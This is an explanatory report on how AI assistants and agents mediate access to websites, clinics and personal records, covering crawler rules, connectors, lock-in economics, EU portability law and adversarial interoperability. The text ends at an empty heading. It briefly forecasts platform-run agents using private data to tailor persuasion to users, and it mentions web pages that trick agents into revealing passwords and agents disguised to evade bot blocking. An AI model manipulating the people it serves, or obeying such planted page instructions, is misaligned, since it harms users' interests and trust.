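# AI Assistants as Intermediaries: Lock-in, Interoperability and Control of Access to Websites, Public Services and Personal Records

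## How an AI assistant comes between a person and a service

An AI assistant is a product that uses a language model to answer questions and carry out tasks for a user. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text in reply. People first used assistants mostly to ask questions, but they now also use them to compare prices, fill in forms, fetch records and deal with public offices. An assistant, or a part of one, that does such tasks is called an agent.

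Nearly every such task involves a service that somebody else runs, such as a newspaper, a bank, a hospital or a tax office. When a person reaches the service through an assistant, the firm behind the assistant and the makers of the phone and browser gain some influence over which services that person finds and on what terms they can use them. The service's operator may also allow or block the assistant.

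### The web before assistants

A browser, such as Chrome, Safari or Firefox, fetches web pages and displays them. A server is the computer that holds the pages and sends them out. When someone clicks a link, the browser sends a request to the server at the address in the link, and the server returns the page. Both follow open protocols, which are published rules for communication that anyone may implement without asking or paying an owner. Anyone can therefore write a browser, set up a server or link to a page. Arcep, the French telecoms regulator, traces the openness of the internet to this design in *Generative AI* (2026), which describes a decentralised network where people exchange information without prior authorisation.

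Private pages also require a login, where the user proves who they are, usually with a password and often with a code sent to a phone. The server then gives the browser a cookie, a short string that the browser sends back with each later request, and the server treats whoever presents that string as the user. Encryption hides the exchange from the networks that carry it. When a patient logs in to her clinic's website, normally only she and the clinic can see the page's contents.

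There were already intermediaries between people and websites before AI assistants. Every request passed through an internet provider, and a 2015 EU regulation requires providers to treat traffic equally, whatever its sender, destination or content. Search engines, social networks and app stores later became software gateways. But people who knew a site's address could still bypass the search engine, and those who used it still ended up on the site. Arcep regards assistants as a further gateway because people who use them may never reach the site. The assistant picks the sources, rewrites them and returns a single answer, or it deals with the service on the person's behalf.

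### How many people use assistants

On 29 September, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion across all its products. ChatGPT alone had about that many by early December, up from more than 900 million in February, according to Faisal (2026) in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. Google's Gemini app had more than 1 billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to Alphabet figures cited by Rijo (2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. The weekly and monthly figures are not directly comparable, since a monthly count includes people who open the app only once that month.

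Rijo also cites estimates by the measurement firm Comscore of how Americans divide their prompts among seven assistants. ChatGPT's share fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Comscore gave no panel size or margin of error, and new users could account for part of the shift. Still, the market has not settled on one product.

Many people come across an AI assistant in a product they already use, without looking for one. AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, had over 1 billion monthly users by July, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*. Arcep lists other examples, including Microsoft's Copilot in Windows and the Edge browser, and Meta AI in WhatsApp. Perplexity and OpenAI have instead released their own browsers, Comet and ChatGPT Atlas, with their assistants built in.

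### Answering from pages already collected

For example, a patient might want to postpone Tuesday's dermatology appointment by a week. Her clinic has a public website and a portal where patients log in to manage their bookings. An assistant can deal with the clinic in three ways, the simplest of which is to read pages that a crawler has already copied.

A crawler is a program that automatically discovers and scans websites so that a search engine or an assistant can look things up later. Google distinguishes it from a fetcher, which typically makes a single request on behalf of a user, such as when someone asks an assistant to read a particular page. With either, the assistant can find the clinic's phone number, opening hours and rule on late cancellations. Neither program has the patient's login, so the assistant cannot see her booking or change anything.

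The assistant's provider sees her question, which reveals that she is seeing a dermatologist. If the assistant answers from a stored copy of the clinic's page, no request reaches the clinic's server, so the clinic never learns that a patient asked. Websites, including government sites, lose visits this way.

A clinic that objects can say so in robots.txt, a text file on its server that sets out which crawlers may visit which pages. OpenAI runs separate crawlers for search (OAI-SearchBot) and for training (GPTBot), so a site can appear in ChatGPT's search results while keeping its text out of future models' training. *Check if your brand is visible to AI Search*, a guide by the marketing firm ICODA, quotes OpenAI's rule that sites that opt out of the search crawler do not appear in ChatGPT's search answers, though they may still appear as plain links. Most sites have not made an explicit choice.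 In a September 2026 sample of 668,523 sites, 13% had rules for named AI crawlers, according to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*.

Robots.txt is a request that a program's operator can ignore. Google's common crawlers always respect it on automatic crawls, but Google states that its fetchers generally ignore it when a user has asked for the fetch. OpenAI appears to have moved the same way. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that on 9 December 2025 OpenAI removed wording under which ChatGPT-User, its fetcher for users' requests, would follow robots.txt. To keep out a fetcher that ignores the file, a site has to block it at the server, often with bot protection from a company such as Cloudflare or Akamai. OpenAI tells advertisers to check for such blocks too when its crawlers can't get through, which suggests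 that some sites block crawlers unintentionally.

A site can fairly easily recognise crawlers and fetchers from the large companies. Their requests include a name, and the companies publish the internet addresses these programs use, so the site can detect an impostor.

### Operating a browser

An agent can also use the clinic's portal much as the patient would. The software sends the model a screenshot or the text of the page, the model chooses the next step, such as clicking "My appointments", and the browser carries it out. This repeats until the appointment has been rescheduled or the agent stops to ask for approval. The great attraction of this method is that it requires no preparation by the service, and most services have made none. However, a redesigned page or an unexpected pop-up can make it fail.

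If the browser runs on the patient's own computer, the agent can use her browser's cookies and her home internet address, so the clinic receives requests that look very like hers. If it runs on the provider's servers, the requests come from the provider's addresses, and the patient has to log in there, which leaves a session with her medical portal open on those servers. In both cases the provider usually receives the contents of every page the agent opens, because the model that reads them usually runs in the provider's data centre. Those pages may hold far more than a date and a time, such as test results on the portal's front page.

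The agent's maker therefore has partial control over whether the clinic can tell that an agent is present. PPC Land's *Google Agent joins the crawler list* explains that Google publishes a separate list of IP addresses for its browsing agent, Google-Agent, and classes it with the fetchers that ignore robots.txt. Some agents also attach a cryptographic signature to each request, which a site can verify. Momentic's *AI user agents, bots and crawlers to watch (October 2026 update)* (2026) lists OpenAI's cloud browser and part of Google-Agent's traffic as examples. An agent in the patient's own browser has no such identifier unless its maker adds one. Without one, the clinic has to guess from behaviour, such as a form completed within a second.

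The clinic can refuse the assistant with bot protection, a puzzle meant for humans, a code sent to the patient's phone or a clause in its terms of use. People disagree about whether it should be free to refuse, and Amazon and Perplexity have gone to court on this point over the Comet browser. TollBit (2026), a company that helps publishers charge AI bots for access, explains the agents' side of the argument, which is that an agent directed by a person acts more like a browser than a crawler, and browsers do not check robots.txt. The comparison is sound in that a person directs both, but it is weaker on privacy because a conventional browser does not normally send the contents of a medical portal to another company for processing.

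### Calling a connector

An API (application programming interface) is a documented way for one program to request data or actions from another. A clinic's booking system might offer an API with functions to list a patient's appointments, list free slots and move an appointment. A connector is a ready-made link between an assistant and a service, usually over an API. OpenAI (2025) introduced apps that work inside ChatGPT and a kit for building them. Many connectors across the industry now use the Model Context Protocol, a shared format for presenting a service's functions to a model.

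In a common arrangement, the patient sets up the connector once. The assistant sends her to the clinic's own login page, where she signs in and approves a list of things the assistant may do. The clinic's login system then issues a token, a string that the assistant attaches to its requests and that grants only those permissions. The assistant never receives her password, and she can cancel the token without changing the password. This is called delegated access, which means access by software acting on the instruction and with the permission of a person who is entitled to that access. An agent in a browser may also have her permission, but it normally uses a cookie that opens everything she could open herself, while a token can be limited to one part of her records.

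When an assistant uses a clinic's API, the assistant's provider sees what the API returns, perhaps four dates and a doctor's name, and the clinic sees which assistant is calling and for which patient. However, more parties can block this kind of access. The clinic may never build an API, or may build one that lists appointments but cannot move them. The assistant's provider may decline to offer the connector.

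One errand can involve all of these methods without the user noticing. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (2 December 2026) describes "dots", assistants that take on continuing responsibilities across a person's apps. In one example, a dot notices a $300 price cut on a television the user bought a few weeks earlier, checks the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. The policy is probably on a public page. The purchase record is more likely in an email account, which needs a connector, and the refund may require a form on the store's website.

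### The points of control

Six parties can each help or hinder the patient's request, and none of them needs the others' agreement to hinder it.

- The model provider decides which tasks the assistant will attempt, which sources and services it tries first, and what it remembers about the patient afterwards.
- The device maker decides which assistant opens when she presses a button on her phone, and whether an assistant may read the screen or act inside other apps.
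- The browser maker decides whether an agent may operate pages at all, and whether a rival's assistant gets the same powers as its own.
- Whoever runs the connector directory, the catalogue from which users add connectors, decides which clinics and booking companies appear there and under what conditions.
- The operator of the login system decides whether software can obtain a token, what the token covers and how soon it expires. This may be the clinic, but it may also be a government identity scheme or a company whose accounts people use to sign in elsewhere.
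- The service, here the clinic, decides whether to offer an API, what to put in robots.txt and how hard to fight automated visitors.

The same company often holds several of these positions. Google makes Gemini, the Chrome browser and the Android operating system, and many websites accept a Google account as a login. OpenAI has a model, a browser and a catalogue of apps. A company that holds several positions has more ways to become a gatekeeper, a firm that others must go through to reach their users.

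### Four separate questions

The word "openness", applied to assistants, refers to at least four different properties, and a product can do well on one and badly on another. Arguments about assistants often treat them as a single property.

Suppose the patient's assistant has learned over two years which doctors she sees and which mornings she works. A rival assistant would start without this information. If losing it keeps her from switching to a better or cheaper rival, she is locked in, however many clinics her current assistant can reach.

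Interoperability is the ability of separately made systems to exchange data and requests and to act on them. It is largely technical. If a clinic keeps its bookings in a paper diary, neither a law nor a software company's goodwill will let an agent move an appointment.

A service can forbid a connection that is technically easy to make. For example, an AI agent can use a clinic's portal through a browser until the clinic blocks it. Whether the patient's permission should override the clinic's refusal is a question about rights.

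In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) distinguish a representative, who acts for one party as a lawyer should, from a go-between, who works between the parties as a matchmaker does. They also ask whose interests the intermediary advances and how far it determines what the parties can do with each other. In their view, today's large platforms are go-betweens that serve themselves and shape how the parties deal with each other. They expect agents controlled by such companies to do the same by default, and propose "agent advocates" that would answer only to the user and might run on the user's own hardware.

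That is a forecast, but the commercial pressure behind it is visible. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that advertising in ChatGPT reached an annualised $1 billion less than 200 days after launch, with tens of thousands of advertisers. Rijo quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, describing the company's approach to AI in Search as building the experience first, "followed by monetization". A patient who asks for a dermatologist with a free slot next week is therefore no longer the provider's only customer, though advertising revenue does not prove that advertisers influence the answers. An assistant that ran on her own computer and served only her, without advertisers, would avoid that conflict, but the clinic's portal could still block it.

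## Lock-in and the cost of leaving an assistant

A patient who switches to a rival assistant loses what the old one has learned about her. Economists have studied such losses since the 1980s, in markets like banking, telephones and software, and their models help predict who ends up bearing them.

### What counts as lock-in

Lock-in occurs when switching costs are so high that a user or supplier stays with a product even when a rival is better or cheaper. The switching cost is everything they would lose or have to redo by leaving.

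Suppose a rival assistant would be worth $40 more to the patient over the next year than her present one, counting both quality and price. If she values the time and convenience she would lose by moving at $60, she stays, and she is locked in. If she values them at $20, she leaves. If the rival is no better than her present assistant, she also stays, but she is not locked in because she has no better product to move to.

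Popularity is different from lock-in, since a product can have a billion users who could each leave tomorrow without difficulty. Comscore's estimates of each assistant's share of prompts measure popularity and do not directly show how hard it was for any one person to leave.

Habit is hard to separate from lock-in. Someone who opens the same app every morning and has never considered another might lose almost nothing by switching. An export tool would not change her behaviour, though a different default on her phone might. Some economists count this kind of habit as a switching cost. Here, "switching cost" covers only what a person would still lose after deciding to switch.

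### Cheap offers first, higher prices later

Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, argues that switching costs arise because a buyer wants her own purchases to be compatible with each other over time. For example, a patient's second year with an assistant is worth more to her because it builds on the first.

A simple model shows how much a user's switching cost is worth to her provider. Suppose every firm spends c to serve one user for a year, and competition has brought rivals' prices down to c. The user values either product at v and has a switching cost of s. She gets v − p if she stays and pays a price p, and v − c − s if she leaves. She therefore stays as long as p is no higher than c + s. Her provider can charge her that much, provided the assistant is worth at least that to her, and make a profit of s.

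If an assistant costs its provider $8 a month, or $96 a year, and switching costs a user $60, the provider can charge $156 a year, or $13 a month. The user will not switch to a rival that offers the same service for $8 a month.

Firms anticipate this, so they compete for new users. If each new user will bring in an extra $60 in the second year, a firm can afford to take $60 off the first, cutting the price to $36, or $3 a month. Ignoring interest, the user then pays $192 over two years, the same as she would have paid with no switching cost. Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, survey research on this pattern, in which firms use introductory offers and price wars to gain power over customers later. They accept that this early competition can sometimes replace ordinary competition, but judge that incompatible products more often soften competition and help incumbents.

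A first-year discount offsets the higher price in the second year only if users foresee that price and firms can discount by the full amount. Even then, a user may spend the second year with a product she would have left if leaving were free.

The most that the incumbent can charge also falls when a rival pays people to switch. A $30 credit for new customers would cut it from $156 to $126. A tool that halved the work of moving would have the same effect, so a rival has a good reason to build one.

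Most people pay nothing for their assistant. ChatGPT had about 100 million paying subscribers in early December, less than a tenth of its weekly users. The rest put up with advertising, tighter usage limits or looser privacy terms, and the provider can make these worse until they bother the user as much as a $60 annual charge would.

A provider that must charge old and new customers the same price can set it low to attract newcomers or high to earn more from people who will stay anyway. Attracting newcomers matters more while a market is growing fast, so prices can be low today even if lock-in is substantial.

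### Network effects

A network effect exists when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. In 1985, the economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro modelled a market in which buyers will pay more for a product if they expect more people to use it or a compatible one. They found that firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility even where society would gain from it, while firms with small networks tend to favour it.

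Network effects can lock people in even when each person's own switching cost is tiny. A new messaging app takes a minute to install but is of little use until the user's friends install it too. If a switching cost is the only barrier, anyone willing to bear it can leave without waiting for others.

Assistants mostly lack direct network effects, since the patient gains nothing when her neighbour picks the same one. *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics that argues against early regulation of AI markets, gives this as one of its main reasons for doubting that a single firm will take the whole market. An indirect effect is more plausible, in which an assistant with many users attracts services that build connectors for it, and the connectors attract more users. Kapoor and colleagues add that companies could design their agents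 to work best with other agents from the same platform. Companies have yet to make these design choices, but if the clinic's reception software came from the provider of the patient's assistant, and rescheduling went more smoothly for that reason, assistants would gain a direct network effect.

### Charging services for access to users

A clinic that doesn't use an assistant itself can still become dependent on the ones its patients use. If each patient relies on a single assistant, the clinic has to be present on all of them, because no other assistant reaches the same patients. The economist Mark Armstrong calls this a competitive bottleneck, in which platforms compete for users but each has a monopoly over access to the users it has won.

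In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, 6,000 use only assistant A and 4,000 use only assistant B. If an assistant lists the town's clinic, one in a hundred of its users books a visit through it each year, and the clinic makes $50 on each visit.

| | Bookings | Clinic's profit before fees | Most the assistant can charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 60 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Assistant B | 40 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

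Even if B cut its fee to zero, A could still charge $3,000, because being on B does not bring the clinic any of A's users. In the worst case, the clinic pays all $5,000.

Now suppose 3,000 of A's users also use B, and will find the clinic through whichever assistant lists it. For a clinic that is already on B, joining A adds only 30 bookings, so A can charge at most $1,500. B can still charge $2,000 for the people only B reaches. The clinic keeps $1,500. Ordinary routes to the clinic, such as the phone, also limit what A can charge. In the original example, if a third of the people who book through A would otherwise have phoned, A brings only 40 extra bookings and can charge at most $2,000.

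The fee could take the form of a listing charge, a commission, an advertisement that the clinic has to buy to appear near the top, or a requirement to use the assistant's own payment system.

Users may benefit considerably from this. A's $3,000 is 50 cents a year per user, and a hundred similar businesses would bring in $50 per user. If A and B compete hard, they will spend much of that on keeping their assistants free and improving them. In Armstrong's model, the services pay for this competition, and too few of them join. An overview co-written by Tirole (2005) defines two-sided markets as those where the structure of prices matters, not only their level. A regulator who looked only at what users pay would see a free product and miss what the clinic pays.

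### What accumulates inside an assistant

The size of s depends on what a user would have to leave behind. The Data Transfer Initiative (DTI) is a nonprofit that works with technology companies on moving personal data between services. DTI's *The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", meaning everything around the model, including its tools, its memory of the user, her files and the limits on what the agent may do. The model is the same for everyone, so anything particular to the patient is in the harness or in separate storage, and DTI finds it unclear where much of it is kept.

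| What builds up | Can the user take it to a rival today? |
|---|---|
| Chat history | Often. ChatGPT and Claude export it as a file, and some rivals import such files. |
| Memory: stored facts and preferences | As text that the user copies and pastes. |
| Project files and generated images | By hand. Gemini's import tool leaves them out. |
| Connectors | No. The user adds each one again, if the new assistant offers it. |
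| Granted permissions | No. The user logs in to each service and approves the new assistant. |
| Payment details | No. The user enters them again. |
| Automated routines | No. The user can copy the wording of an instruction but has to set the routine up again. |

A user who switches assistants can retype a card number in a minute, but granting permissions again takes longer because the token a clinic issued to the old assistant doesn't work with the new one. A patient who has connected her clinic, bank, email and calendar must log in to all four again, and the new assistant may not have a connector for every service.

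Users can reduce the loss in advance. Social Media Examiner advises keeping instructions and background documents in an outside folder, such as one on Google Drive or Dropbox, and connecting ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to it. Users can then change assistants without moving the files, though they now depend on the folder's provider.

### The import tools of 2026

Moving a memory from one assistant to another became much easier in early 2026. The Decoder reports that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, pioneered the method when some users were already looking to leave ChatGPT and OpenAI had drawn criticism for a military deal that Anthropic had turned down on ethical grounds. Google followed on 26 March. *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026), the announcement by a Gemini product manager, acknowledges that starting over with an assistant that does not know you "can feel daunting".

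To transfer memories, a user pastes a prompt supplied by the new assistant into the old one, which writes out what it has stored about her. She then pastes the result into the new assistant. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* provides a prompt instructing the old assistant to list every stored memory, in the user's own words where possible, and confirm that nothing is missing. Claude turns the result into separate entries that she can review. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude may not always incorporate imported memories. Because Claude's memory focuses on work, it may also drop unrelated personal details. For example, it could keep a patient's job title but omit her skin condition.

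The two companies do not need an agreement, since the user is only asking her old assistant a question. But the old provider's model writes the answer, so it could leave things out, and she would have no easy way to tell.

Users can move whole conversations from one assistant to another as files. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* says that an export can take up to seven days to arrive and that the download link expires after 24 hours. People with Business, Enterprise or Healthcare accounts cannot export their own data and have to ask whoever runs the workspace. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* sets a limit of 5 GB per file and five files a day. After the import, users can search and continue their old conversations in Gemini. Thurrott's *Google Makes it Easier to Switch to Gemini* notes that the import leaves out project files, as well as images and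 other files that the previous app generated.

At launch, Google limited the import to adults with personal accounts and left out the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It has since announced the tools for UK users in *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*.

Moving chat history between assistants is easier in some directions than in others. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that Google and Meta accept chat files from other services, while Claude accepts a memory summary. At universities that use its education product, OpenAI lets people upload an exported conversation to a new chat, but only as reference material for that chat. This pattern fits Katz and Shapiro's finding about large and small networks reasonably well. The challengers have built import tools, while ChatGPT, which has the most to lose, mainly offers the export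 that European law requires anyway.

Moving everything also has a drawback, because imported chats come under the new company's terms. Google uses them to improve its services, including by training its models. Tech and Social Cohesion describes a free tool from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, that reads a ChatGPT or Claude export on the user's own computer and flags conversations about topics such as health, money and location. The user can then remove those conversations before uploading the rest. Users currently have to install the programming language Python first, which rules out most people.

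### Will assistants lock people in?

The case for expecting lock-in has four steps.

1. An assistant becomes more useful as it learns about its user and connects to more of her services.
2. She cannot cheaply take that knowledge and those connections to a rival.
3. She therefore comes to rely on one assistant for most tasks.
4. The provider takes advantage of this, at her expense or at the expense of the services that want to reach her.

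Kapoor and colleagues emphasise most the tacit knowledge of the user that an assistant gains over years of interactions, which they expect to make its service vastly better. Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Protocols and Power*, also argue that large platforms are rebuilding their defences around "context", the data about users and projects that improves results with each conversation or uploaded file. Neither work quantifies the improvement, which surely varies by task. The previous year's conversations may help an assistant a great deal when the user is writing a novel, but to move a dermatology appointment it needs only the date, the clinic and the user's calendar.

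A new assistant could also recover much of the context from other sources. If the patient connects it to her email, it can find her doctors' names in old appointment letters within minutes. Google has an advantage because Gemini can draw on Gmail, Photos and Search history when the user allows it, while rivals need connectors to reach the same records.

The import tools have weakened the second step without removing it. Users can now move chats and plainly stated facts fairly easily, but not permissions and routines. These matter more as people hand over tasks instead of asking questions, so switching could become harder even while the import tools improve. It can be harder still for companies that build products on a provider's model. *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, a post on the Mozilla.ai blog, points out that when memory sits inside a provider's API, developers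 cannot easily query, edit or export particular facts.

Whether people rely on one assistant is the least well documented of the four. Android Authority reports that people tend to stick with one chatbot to keep their memory and history. MemoryPlugin's *How to Sync Memory Across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, and More* claims that most people who work with AI use more than one tool, but the company sells software for those people. Neither source gives figures. Comscore estimates shares of prompts, so a 50% share for ChatGPT could mean that half the people use only ChatGPT or that everyone uses it half the time.

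People can easily use several assistants, since the main ones have free versions. But a person might put the same medical question to three chatbots and give only one of them access to her clinic's portal. That one is then the only assistant through which the clinic can reach her. Surveys that only ask how many assistants people use would therefore overstate the clinic's freedom to refuse a fee charged by that assistant's provider.

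On whether providers will exploit their position, ICLE points to the market's openness so far, arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic would hardly have risen as they did if the large platforms could have turned their data into dominance. DTI's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) adds that people have been choosing AI services for their values rather than their performance, sometimes in quick reaction to the news. This is good evidence that assistants have not yet locked in most of their users, but weaker evidence about the future. Farrell and Klemperer's survey suggests that firms expecting to lock in users later will compete fiercely for them at this stage, with free plans and generous offers. The people who have already switched are also likely to be those with the least to lose by leaving. A better test will come when growth slows and providers have fewer newcomers to attract. If providers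 then raise prices or add advertising, and long-standing users complain but stay, concerns about lock-in will have proved justified.

### Legal rights to take data elsewhere

Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to data portability. They can obtain the personal data they have "provided" to an organisation in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format, and pass it on to another. They can also ask the first organisation to send the data directly to the second where this is technically feasible. The right covers automated processing based on their consent or on a contract with them.

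The main limit on Article 20 is the word "provided". European data protection authorities read it to include what a person typed and what a service observed about her, but not what the service inferred. If the patient tells her assistant that she cannot do Mondays, she has provided that fact. A log showing that she usually opens the app at 7 a.m. is observed data. A note that she probably has a chronic skin condition, which the assistant worked out from her questions, is inferred, so Article 20 does not cover it. Much of an assistant's memory is inferred. Microsoft, for example, describes Copilot's memories as things the assistant infers from chats, such as a person's job role or the skills she wants to improve.

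Article 15 of the GDPR also entitles her to a copy of all the personal data that a company holds about her, including inferences. It does not require the company to supply the copy in a form that a rival's software can read, or to send it to the rival. This gap may matter less for assistants than for older services, because a new assistant that receives two years of conversations can draw the same inferences again.

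Companies have complied mostly by offering downloads. DTI reports that direct transfers remain rare and doubts that technical feasibility is still the obstacle. The AI Downside's *Can You Get Your Data Out of an AI Tool?* (2026) says the law seldom forces a company to build a working export button. *Data Portability Revisited*, a law article covering the United States and the EU, argues that the legal idea of portability still favors service providers over the people whose data is at stake.

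The Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's law for the largest platforms, is more demanding. Article 6(9) requires a designated gatekeeper to give users, and any third party a user authorises, free and effective portability of the data the user provided or generated through activity on the service. This includes continuous, real-time access, so an authorised rival assistant could keep receiving a user's Google Search history as it grows, instead of relying on a one-off download that is out of date the next day. The wording covers more than the data a user "provided", although it does not plainly cover a company's own conclusions about the user.

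Article 6(9) applies only to the services for which the European Commission has designated a firm. The DMA may also cover an assistant built into a designated service, such as AI Mode in Google Search, but whether it covers standalone assistants is less certain. The law's list of services includes search engines, browsers and virtual assistants, and ICLE explains that a provider cannot become a gatekeeper through a product that fits none of the listed categories, however many people use it. Lawyers disagree about how broadly the existing categories apply. During the Commission's first review of the law, the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, and others called on it to designate virtual assistants and chatbots.

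### A common format for conversations

Even a company that wants to import its rivals' data must handle a different file layout from each. DTI's *An inflection point for personal AI portability* (2024) argued that ad hoc downloads are no substitute for end-to-end portability, which requires a shared format and tools at both ends. If seven assistants had no shared format, each would need an importer for the other six, or 42 importers in all. With a shared format, each would need only one exporter and one importer, or 14 tools in all.

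DTI has since published such a format for conversation histories, developed with the AI company Inflection. It covers messages, their context and data such as dates. DTI also has a trust registry, a scheme for vetting companies that receive personal data. It is extending the registry to AI services because a fake assistant could steal people's chats by offering to import them.

The principles in DTI's *AI & Data Portability* go beyond Article 20 in one important way, by letting users take the personal data that a service uses to customise its behaviour. On a natural reading, that would include inferred memories. Training data and the model itself are excluded. The principles are voluntary, and DTI takes no position on whether governments should make them law. In September DTI judged progress on portability "inconsistent and very incomplete", with chat histories the best understood part and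 the richer data behind agents the least.

If two assistant companies agree on a shared file format, the patient can move her conversations from one assistant to the other. She cannot transfer permission to use her clinic's portal this way, because only the clinic can issue the new assistant a token.

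## Interoperability with and without the platform's consent

If the clinic never issues the new assistant a token, the patient can still log in through a browser and let the assistant use the portal as she would. Researchers disagree about how much this will reduce lock-in and who would benefit.

### Three ways to connect products

Firms can agree to make their products work together, and they do not need a contract if they adopt a common standard, as phone and headphone makers can with Bluetooth. But the firms still set the limits on compatibility, as the writer Cory Doctorow points out in *Competitive compatibility* (2021). A phone's software can reject a rival's cheaper headphones even if they follow the standard, and the phone maker can tighten the limits without notice.

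The law can also require a firm to make its products interoperable. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2026) cites as an example the European Commission's 2004 decision requiring Microsoft to disclose the specifications of proprietary protocols. Doctorow supports such requirements as a starting point but warns that they can come to limit what rivals may build.

Permissionless interoperability needs no consent from the existing product's maker. Doctorow has called it "adversarial interoperability" and, more recently, "competitive compatibility". One example from EFF, a US digital rights group, is Samba, free software that let Macs and Unix machines join office networks running on a proprietary Microsoft protocol. Budgeting apps that copied data from bank websites are another example. People who build such tools often have to exploit defects in the existing product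 or disguise the tool as an ordinary user, and the maker can redesign the product to shut them out. An agent that uses the clinic's portal against the clinic's wishes is in the same position.

### The case that agents will open closed platforms

Marro and Torr argue that agents built on language models make interoperability much cheaper and "effectively unavoidable". They say there is so little of it today because connecting two products takes engineers' time, large platforms profit from keeping users in, and terms of service often forbid automated access.

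Their argument about cost depends on translation between data formats. A clinic's system might store an appointment as "appt_dt: 03/04/2026 0930; prov: LEE", while a calendar app uses a title and a start time written in another order. A programmer would normally have to learn both layouts, write code to convert one into the other, and repair it whenever either changed. A language model can infer that "appt_dt" is the start time and "prov" is the doctor, then write conversion code that can run again without the model. Seven assistants with no shared format would still need 42 importers, but each importer might take a few prompts instead of weeks of work.

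Translation doesn't help if the clinic won't release the data. For that case, Marro and Torr rely on a second premise, that a sufficiently advanced agent can do anything on a computer that a person can. The clinic has to keep its portal usable by patients, so such an agent could use it too, and the clinic gains little by refusing to build an API. Users could then combine services, or leave one without losing their data or contacts, which would weaken lock-in.

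On WebArena, a test in which agents carry out tasks on websites, the best score rose from 8.87% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78.24%. However, *WebForge* (2026) explains that WebArena consists of four self-contained applications that researchers host themselves, and nobody there is trying to keep agents out. The scores therefore show that agents can operate pages designed for people, but not that they could get past a clinic determined to stop them.

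Marro and Torr concede several risks. An agent may match fields wrongly without causing a visible error. In the example above, "03/04" means 3 April in London and 4 March in New York, and a wrong guess puts the appointment on the wrong day. Hastily generated connections pile up, and a change to one website or model can break many of them at once. Attackers can use web pages to trick agents into disclosing passwords. Lock-in may also return at the level of the agent, since a popular agent gains bargaining power over services and may favour those that pay its maker.

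They regard these as engineering and governance problems that can be solved. They also accept that agents should respect the billing, usage limits and contracts that apply to human developers. This is hard to reconcile with the word "unavoidable", because if a clinic's contract forbids automation, an agent that honours it still needs the clinic's consent.

### Agents that serve platforms

Kapoor and colleagues share much of this optimism about the technology. They imagine an agent that creates a single group chat for people on different messaging services, whether or not those services cooperate. But they expect such help only from agents that answer to the user, and they think large platforms will supply most agents by default. Those companies already have the users, hold data on how people work, need a return on billions of dollars of AI investment, and can buy promising rivals.

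They expect such agents to deepen surveillance as well as lock-in. Today's recommendation systems rely mostly on statistical patterns across many people, and any one targeted advertisement usually has little effect. An agent that knows a patient's bank balance, emails and medical worries could tailor its persuasion to her. She would also have fewer chances to notice, because she would no longer compare the options herself. A traveller can now arrange a second stay directly with an Airbnb host, but may never think of it if an agent makes all the bookings.

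Their alternative, an "agent advocate" that answers only to its user, depends on public access to computing power and to capable models that no platform owns, open standards for interoperability and safety, and market rules that stop platforms from shutting out independent agents.

The supply of models is the most advanced of these. Developers can already download capable models, though by late 2026 the best were Chinese and some months behind the leading closed models. Kapoor and colleagues worry that Meta and Google could use their licences to forbid agents that take business from them, and that Chinese models must follow Communist Party rules. They also expect that advocates will, for some time, need more computing power than a personal device can provide. They do not estimate what public provision would cost.

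The proposed standards include credentials that identify an agent and whoever is responsible for it, shared protocols, and clearing houses that check transactions between agents for fraud. Companies have already published agent protocols, and some agents sign their requests. But a clinic can use the credential that identifies an honest agent to refuse it. Standards could therefore make independent agents easier to exclude unless the standards come with a right of access.

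That right would have to come from market regulation. Kapoor and colleagues suggest barring platforms from blocking agents on the pages that people use, and perhaps requiring APIs for authorised agents. Any such rule would need exceptions for fraud and overloaded servers, which platforms could abuse to exclude rivals. The EU has ordered firms to open up before, but Kapoor and colleagues consider new US rules for platforms unlikely. Meanwhile, Amazon's case against Perplexity is testing existing US law.

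They acknowledge that a company offering an agent advocate might later turn it into a platform of its own. Open models would let a competitor offer the same model, but the patient's memories and permissions are stored outside the model. She would need to be able to move those too.

### Can websites keep agents out?

*Back to Basics* (2026) measured how often websites blocked an AI agent. The agent presented itself as an ordinary desktop Chrome browser and did not solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs. Nine websites, accounting for 20 of the 300 tasks in the Online-Mind2Web benchmark, blocked the agent's network. Leaving out those tasks raised one version's success rate only from 25.7% to 26.1%, so blocking explained few of its failures. However, the researchers did not count CAPTCHAs at login or sign-up, where a clinic would be most likely to put one.

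*TimeWarp* (2026) predicts that such defences will become stricter. Cloudflare already sends suspected AI crawlers through a maze of decoy pages to waste their resources. But Marro and Torr cite research showing that models are getting better at CAPTCHAs, and harder puzzles also drive away human customers. A service can more easily block or sue a well-known company whose agent identifies itself than an anonymous programmer who disguises one, so strict blocking may stop the more responsible agents first.

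### Cost and reliability

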